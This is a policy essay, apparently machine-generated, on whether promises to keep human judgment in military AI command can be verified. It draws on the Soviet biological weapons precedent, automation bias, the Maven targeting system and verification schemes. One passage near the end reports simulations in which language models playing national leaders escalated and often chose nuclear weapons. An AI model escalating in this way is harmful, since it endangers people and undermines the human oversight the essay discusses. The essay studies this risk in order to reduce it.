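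Shanahan and Kimball both warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, especially under stress. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, add that operators may distrust a system so much that they hesitate when they need to act quickly. They conclude that a promise to keep humans in the loop offers "little more than an illusion of safety". They propose that governments agree on a maximum risk of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and estimate the risk by multiplying together each safeguard's chance of failing.

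An example with invented numbers shows how much deference could matter. An AI warning system reports an attack that is not happening once every ten years on average, so the chance in any year is about 0.1. Other sensors fail to correct the error one time in 1,000, and officers who check the original data miss it one time in 1,000. If a launch follows whenever both safeguards fail, the annual risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million. If the same officers are still in the loop but accept whatever the screen shows, their chance of missing the error becomes 1 and the annual risk rises to 1 in 10,000.

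Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations handle human and organisational factors poorly. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because the result in the example depends heavily on how carefully the officers check. Still, the calculation shows that a pledge would need to protect a person's ability and willingness to disagree with the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A rule requiring only that an officer be on duty would not have guaranteed that judgment.

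### Why a rival cannot check

A program that recommends targets to an officer could also send its recommendations directly to a weapon if engineers connected the two and removed the approval step. The model and the computers might be identical in both cases. A government could require approval in peacetime, show the procedure to foreign visitors, and switch it off in the first hour of a war without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

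Perry World House gives some reason to think changes will be slower than this. Armies gain an advantage from new technology by working it into their training, doctrine and routines, which takes years. A rival might learn about that process from contracts, published manuals and exercises. Some AI standards and testing practices are also partly public, because the technology came from private companies. But this evidence would mostly show that an army was coming to rely on AI, because much of the preparation would be the same whether the system would advise officers or replace them.

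Governments also have good reasons to keep rivals out of their command systems. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military "a well-kept secret", and Su and colleagues describe nuclear command systems as opaque. Inspecting command systems, like inspecting biological laboratories, could expose weaknesses, so even an honest government may refuse inspections.

Even full access to a rival's records would leave doubt about whether its officers were deferring to machines. A log can show when an officer pressed "approve", but not whether the officer had studied the case for an hour or barely looked at it. The speed of the rival's operations gives a rough clue. If its forces regularly attacked new targets within seconds of finding them, nobody could have considered each one for long. Slower attacks would reveal very little, since an officer with time to examine a target might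 still approve it without doing so.

This uncertainty can cause harm even if every government keeps its word. Shanahan argues that the mere belief that a state was reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. A rival that expected a very fast, automated response might feel pressure to speed up its own.

### How training runs differ

The training of the most advanced AI models is easier to observe. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Such a run uses thousands of advanced chips and large amounts of power, cooling equipment and networking equipment. Outsiders can find the data centres and their power supplies. The agreement could also require operators to keep tamper-evident records of what the chips had done. A joint technical body would compare these records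 with chip inventories and could ask for access if they did not match.

Daley does not think this would be simple. The same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the army, so monitors could learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Cryptographic methods might confirm how a chip had been used without revealing the details, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. A developer could split a training run among several companies or countries. With better algorithms, a developer could produce a forbidden ability using a permitted amount of computation. Some models also gain abilities without further training, by reasoning for longer when people use them. Daley therefore considers training computation useful to monitor for now, but not permanently.

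If monitors discover a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is useful but too late to serve as a warning. A training run at least produces evidence while it is going on, whereas a change in who makes decisions at a headquarters may produce none before the first order goes out.

Monitoring how a rival trains AI models would not show how its commanders use them. An army can copy a finished model to a headquarters and run it on far fewer chips than the developer used to train it. Even monitors who measured the training perfectly would know only that the rival could have a powerful model, not whether its generals used it to write summaries or to choose targets.

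### The Maven system in the Iran war

People with much better access than a rival can also struggle to establish what an AI contributed to a decision. The United States used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The best-known system was Maven, supplied by the American data-analysis company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

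That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone considered a particular target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. So a promise that humans approve strikes is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were checking and what they checked.

One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

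These explanations are hard to separate. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military site, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake. If the software displayed a warning and an officer ignored it, the failure was partly human. Over-reliance on AI, or deference, would mean that officers accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have questioned. Investigators would have to judge what the officers would have done without the system to establish that.

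Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The two statements are consistent, because Amodei could describe the rule for approving strikes without knowing how much the model had influenced this one.

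Others may know the answer. A company that supplies a model may see little of how the military uses it in classified work, and the Pentagon may know more than it has released. Pentagon investigators can presumably find out what Maven displayed and who approved the strike. They can also question the officers, who may misremember and have reason to protect themselves. Iranian investigators could examine the site and any remains of the weapon, but they could not learn from these how the Americans had chosen the target.

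## Which lessons carry over to pledges about military AI

Someone who knew only the outline of the Soviet case might conclude that a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is worthless, or even dangerous. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States honestly gave up biological weapons.
2. The Soviet Union could not confirm that it had.
3. The Soviet Union secretly built up its own biological weapons, in breach of a treaty.
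4. A rival would be just as unable to confirm a pledge about AI in military command.
5. A rival would therefore respond to such a pledge by secretly handing military decisions to AI.

There is some truth in each premise, but together they do not establish the conclusion.

### Testing the premises

The American pledge was honest in the most important sense. The army destroyed its stocks, and the CIA's small store of poisons was not a military program. But leaders' honesty would guarantee less with AI, because officers can stop using their own judgment without being told to, while nobody could restart germ production without an order, a plant and staff. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a chain of AI systems that processes satellite and radar data and gives a national leader a confident recommendation. The government would have kept its promise to have a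 human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information with which to judge the advice.

The Soviet Union could partly confirm the American pledge. Its diplomats and spies could follow the destruction of the stocks, and they never found a hidden American program. The Soviet government still lacked certainty, and Brezhnev may not have received an honest summary of the evidence.

The Soviet violation is beyond serious doubt, despite what Russian officials now say. But using it to make a prediction about AI requires assuming that Moscow cheated because it could not check what Washington was doing, and there is little evidence for that. The Soviet program was already forty years old when Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the people who pushed to expand it had their own reasons.

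The argument also conflates Moscow's ability to check on Washington with Washington's ability to check on Moscow. Soviet cheating was safe because Washington could not see what Moscow was doing. Any difficulty in confirming Nixon's promise did not matter if Soviet leaders believed him and took advantage of him, and if they disbelieved him, they saw no American restraint to exploit.

A pledge about AI in military command would probably be harder to verify than Nixon's was. Lin points out that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running. A determined government could disguise the code's purpose even from inspectors. He concludes that any agreement limiting AI for military purposes would be "fundamentally unverifiable". That is too sweeping for the training of large models, which requires visible data centres, but it applies to the use of a finished model inside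 a headquarters.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of the kind of verification missing from pledges about military AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can similarly measure whether an officer is exercising judgment.

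### How writers on AI agreements use the treaty

Published work on AI agreements makes parts of the argument from precedent, usually to show that such agreements need verification. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) make the fullest use of the BWC in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which compares it with four other arrangements covering nuclear technology, chemical weapons and exports. They conclude that the Soviet program went undetected under the BWC because the treaty had no robust verification and relied on states to report on themselves. In their account, only defectors exposed the program.

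This is true but incomplete. The Sverdlovsk outbreak had already led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union publicly, and routine visits to declared sites would probably have missed the program too. Wasil and colleagues also write that the Soviet Union prepared some germs for intercontinental missiles, but the program's main historians found that the Soviets never completed such a weapon.

Their own account of nuclear inspections makes the contrast less sharp. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the power to inspect Iran, but an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then went in and found violations. So inspectors with real powers also needed someone to tell them where to look, but they could then inspect the sites, which nobody managed to do at Russia's military institutes.

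*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the BWC in one sentence, which says that the treaty lacks formal verification and "has been notoriously violated". A reader could easily assume that the lack of verification caused the violations. A right to inspect also does little good if governments are unwilling to use it. The paper notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of another, but that none has ever taken place.

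The best evidence that verification works comes from nuclear treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined three treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive monitoring. He found only one official allegation of a secret, serious violation. The United States made it about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 26 years after that treaty entered into force. But governments may accept close monitoring mainly when they already mean to comply. If the BWC had required similar monitoring, the Soviet Union might have refused to sign it.

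Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear policy as a stand-in for policy on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, both for simplicity and because nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile powers agreeing on verification. Much of that record comes from missiles and launchers that inspectors could count. Command software is more like a germ laboratory, whose purpose is hard to see from outside, so their simplification leaves out biological weapons, the more relevant case for military AI.

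No member of the Biological Weapons Convention has ever withdrawn, but the Soviet Union violated the treaty while remaining a member, so the absence of withdrawals is poor evidence of compliance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to complete a large data centre. Finke expects governments to keep such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, but a violation damages a government's reputation only if someone discovers it.

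The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to how the Soviet secret got out, because it plans for informants. The paper discusses how to protect them, including by granting asylum, and cites as one precedent a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Informants could matter just as much for AI in military command, since headquarters staff would know if someone had removed the step in which an officer approves a strike. But Pasechnik defected about eighteen years after the Soviet program began expanding. If a government removed the approval step on the first day of a war, an informant's warning would probably come too late.

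Most of this work concerns what governments may build, not who decides when to fire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade checks on AI development, and it mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. Little in these papers directly addresses whether a human-judgment pledge can survive without verification.

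### Two other unilateral promises

Even if every premise were sound, one case could not show how rivals usually respond to a promise they cannot check. Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's renunciation with two later unilateral steps: Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing and the cuts in nuclear weapons that George H. W. Bush announced in 1991.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing lasted 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests. The American government had not promised to stop, so it had no violation to hide. Its officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later, and they did not want to be deceived again.

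In September 1991 Bush promised, among other things, to eliminate ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships. His offer included no way to verify the cuts. Some of Gorbachev's senior advisers doubted that the offer was genuine, but about a week later he responded with similar cuts and also took 503 long-range missiles off alert.

The United States did not match the Soviet promise to stop nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union quickly matched the American promise to remove nuclear warheads from ships. Difficulty of checking cannot be the main explanation for the different responses, because a nuclear explosion is usually easier to detect from abroad than a warhead in a ship's magazine.

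Bidgood and Revill point to several other differences. In 1985 the United States was building new nuclear weapons and a missile defence program, so a halt to testing would have hurt it more than it hurt the Soviet Union. By 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals, and both needed money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Relations between the two leaders were also much better.

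This comparison suggests that other countries are unlikely to match a broad pledge about military AI now, because armies are adopting the technology quickly and some would give up more than others. But a pledge that gets a poor response at first can still lead to progress later. Gorbachev's halt helped revive talks on nuclear testing, which led to a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two testing treaties in 1990. In an annex to the study, Rabia Akhtar adds that India and Pakistan have each kept up a unilateral halt to nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty.

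Three cases involving the same two countries cannot establish a rule, but they show that a rival may respond to a unilateral promise by matching it, openly declining to match it, or cheating.

### How germ weapons differ from AI in command

The Soviet precedent is a better guide to AI on some points than on others.

| | Biological weapons around 1969 | AI making military decisions |
|---|---|---|
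| Military value | Low in American eyes, higher in Soviet ones | Doubtful for nuclear launch, possibly high in fast conventional fighting |
| Substitutes | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Human officers, who may be too slow for some tasks |
| Visibility | Secret work needed buildings, equipment and staff | A change in software may leave no outside trace |
| Speed of reversal | Two to three years to reopen the American plant | Possibly minutes, though training takes longer |
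| Legal status | Treaty in force from 1975, without inspections | Mostly policy statements, which need no notice to change |
| Harm to the user | Accidents and disease among its own people | Mistaken attacks and unwanted escalation |

A pledge about military AI is easy to reverse, which makes it harder to believe but also less risky to keep. A government that found its rival delegating decisions to AI could do the same much sooner than the United States could have rebuilt its germ weapons, provided it had the models and had trained people to use them. It therefore takes a smaller risk by pledging first than the United States did in 1969.

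The Biological Weapons Convention was legally binding, but it did not stop the Soviet program. A treaty on human judgment in military AI might do no better without inspections. An honest government would still find it harder to abandon a treaty than a policy statement.

The strongest reason for restraint that does not depend on a rival's behavior is that military AI could harm the country using it. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported a nuclear attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly also have reported an attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the data to see that there was no attack.

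Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a more recent study at King's College London, language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These simulations had no real consequences, and a military would test and adapt a model before relying on it, but the results still give a government another reason to worry about its own system, whether or not its rival uses one.

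### Whether AI judgment is worth having

The comparison with Nixon's decision depends heavily on how much a military would gain by letting AI decide. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) presents evidence on both sides.

It argues that leaders will have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear launches. Politicians are confident in their own judgment, and authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear strike. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions. A system would have no past nuclear wars to train on, and an enemy might manipulate the information it received. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance,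 so the military has less need for a machine that can find and strike them quickly.

If this is right, a pledge about nuclear launch closely resembles Nixon's renunciation, because in both cases a government gives up something it does not want. But the claim about leaders is too strong. A leader like Brezhnev, who disliked making military decisions, might be relieved to follow a machine's advice, even if he would never formally give it authority.

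The case for delegation is stronger in conventional war. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, while Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war" that repeated for months. An army that waited for a person to study each target might lose these contests.

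Many policymakers also believe that a small lead in AI could be decisive, though small leads in weapons usually aren't. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and its fleet still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. The belief about AI may be wrong, but a government that expects to lose everything by falling behind will still find restraint very hard.

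AI judgment is more useful for some military decisions than for others. A country may give up very little military advantage by pledging not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but it could give up a great deal by pledging that humans will choose every target in a conventional war. Nixon's decision offers much less support for the second pledge.

### When restraint depends on the rival

A small model shows why this difference matters. Suppose a government is considering whether to let AI make some kind of military decision. Compared with keeping its own humans in charge, delegating brings it a gain of g0 if its rival keeps humans deciding and g1 if the rival also delegates. Delegating also exposes the government to risks such as mistaken attacks, which the model counts as a loss of c.

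If the government thinks the rival will delegate with probability p, its expected gain is p·g1 + (1 − p)·g0. Restraint is the better choice when

p·g1 + (1 − p)·g0 < c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g0 = 1, g1 = 2 and c = 5. The expected gain can never exceed 2, which is less than c, so restraint is the better choice for every value of p, and the government does not need to know what its rival is doing. Nixon's officials reasoned this way about biological weapons, and the same reasoning may apply to nuclear launch.

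Now let g0 = 2, g1 = 10 and c = 5. The expected gain is 2 + 8p, which is below 5 only when p is below 0.375. A government that puts the chance of delegation at 20% expects a gain of 3.6 and holds back, while one that puts it at 50% expects a gain of 6 and delegates.

If both governments face these second numbers, two outcomes are stable. Both will hold back if each is confident that the other will, and both will delegate if each expects the other to. A false alarm may be enough to end restraint, even if neither government wants an advantage. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is delegating at 30%, then receives a report that is five times as likely if the rival is delegating as if it is not. Its estimate rises to about 68%, well above the threshold, even if the report is untrue.

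Countries are likely to misjudge a rival's military AI. AI Frontiers notes that a rival's AI is much harder to assess than its ships or tanks, and that Americans wrongly believed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

A third government might have g0 = 6, g1 = 7 and c = 5. It gains more than 5 from delegating no matter what its rival does, so proof of the rival's honesty will not change its mind. If Soviet scientists and generals wanted germ weapons for their own purposes, the Soviet Union was in this position.

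The numbers can also change over time. In the second example, if engineers made AI more reliable and c fell from 5 to 3, the threshold would fall from 0.375 to 0.125. A pledge that was easy to keep when the technology was poor could become hard to keep as it improved, even if the rival's behaviour stayed the same.

The model doesn't account for how two automated forces might react to each other in ways neither side expected. If the government's own risk were 5 against a rival that kept humans deciding but 12 against one that delegated, restraint would be the better choice for every p, even with the gains in the second example. Nobody has good evidence for such figures, so research on how opposing military AI systems interact could matter as much as better information about whether the rival is delegating.

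### What could make a pledge sturdier

A government can base its pledge on reasons that hold whatever its rival does. Lin thinks countries should not rely on agreements to limit military AI, but still recommends self-restraint because each country can manage the risks its own systems create. He considers an AI application safer if, for example, people have time to review its output and can compare it with known facts, and the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. By these tests, predicting when missile parts will need replacing is a much safer use than recommending how to respond to an attack.

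Such reasons make a promise more likely to last, but they apply only to decisions for which AI is unreliable or unnecessary. A rival also learns little from them about whether the government would give up something it valued.

The scope of a pledge should be broad and simple because, as with toxins, a narrow rule leaves lawful activities that look like violations. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would be simple, but Lin points out that it would include the software that completes words in an officer's report. It would be more practical to define the pledge by the decisions it covers. A government could promise, for instance, that no AI system will recommend using nuclear weapons, and that people will examine the original data before any attack warning reaches the president. That would cover more than the final order to launch. It might slow warnings, and officials would still argue about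 what counts as a recommendation.

Demonstrative verification is more difficult. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) say that a state should spell out its obligation, publish a procedure for showing compliance, and rely on monitoring tools anyone can use. In one of their examples, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a coded version of each entry, which prevents it from changing the entry later but doesn't reveal it. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, determines which silo the state must open for commercial satellites to photograph. The draw takes place one day before the silo is opened, which is too late to remove a missile.

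If the state secretly kept 150 missiles, at least 50 of the silos on a list without duplicates would be loaded. Each draw would then have a one in four chance of exposing the violation, and after four draws the chance would be about 68%. The state could move missiles to avoid detection, but Patton and Podvig calculate that it would have to load or unload a missile 100 times every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

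An army that tested its officers with false AI recommendations during exercises could adapt part of this method. It could publish coded versions of the records, then release some of the originals, chosen by lottery. This would give outsiders some evidence of how often officers catch mistakes. But a coded version would prove only that nobody had altered the record afterward. Officers might behave differently in a war. The army could also have staged the exercise, so the evidence would depend on its honesty in a way that a satellite photograph of an empty silo does not.

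Openness about doctrine and training may be more useful. In another annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park argues that an army cannot use biological weapons effectively on a large scale without doctrine, training and exercises. Sharing information about them, he suggests, could therefore reassure other countries. He also thinks governments would find it easier to explain how they oversee secret research than to reveal the research itself. For AI, a government could publish what officers must examine before approving a strike, how it trains them to question a recommendation, and who reviews their decisions.

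Public records already help in a similar case. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to tell. They think Russia probably did the same but are much less sure. This kind of evidence is therefore more useful for checking open countries, and does little to reassure them about closed ones. It also helps only if other governments pay attention to it. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile that the United States said violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Washington and most other NATO governments seem to have ignored the event, according to Dmitry Stefanovich, who also contributed to the study.

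Governments can also tell a rival about a pledge before announcing it, which Nixon apparently did not do. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before announcing his halt to testing, and American officials took this as a sign that he wanted publicity, not an agreement. They used the day's notice to publicise their own offer before he spoke. Bush's private briefing in 1991 went much better, but he and Gorbachev already trusted each other. Earlier notice of a pledge about AI would at least give the two sides time to discuss what "human control" means. Tong Zhao, another contributor, suggests letting countries outside the rivalry propose new rules, because Moscow and Beijing are more likely to oppose an idea that comes from Washington.

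Finally, a government should make sure that its own agencies do not secretly contradict its pledge, as the FBI and the US Army did when they sent Moscow false reports of continuing germ weapons work. This is hard because a military may want its rival to believe that it can respond at machine speed, since that could discourage an attack, and the officers who spread such stories may know nothing about the pledge. Someone with authority over both the deception and the pledge would have to check that they do not conflict. The rival could not tell whether a leaked report of automated command was a bluff, a mistake or the truth.
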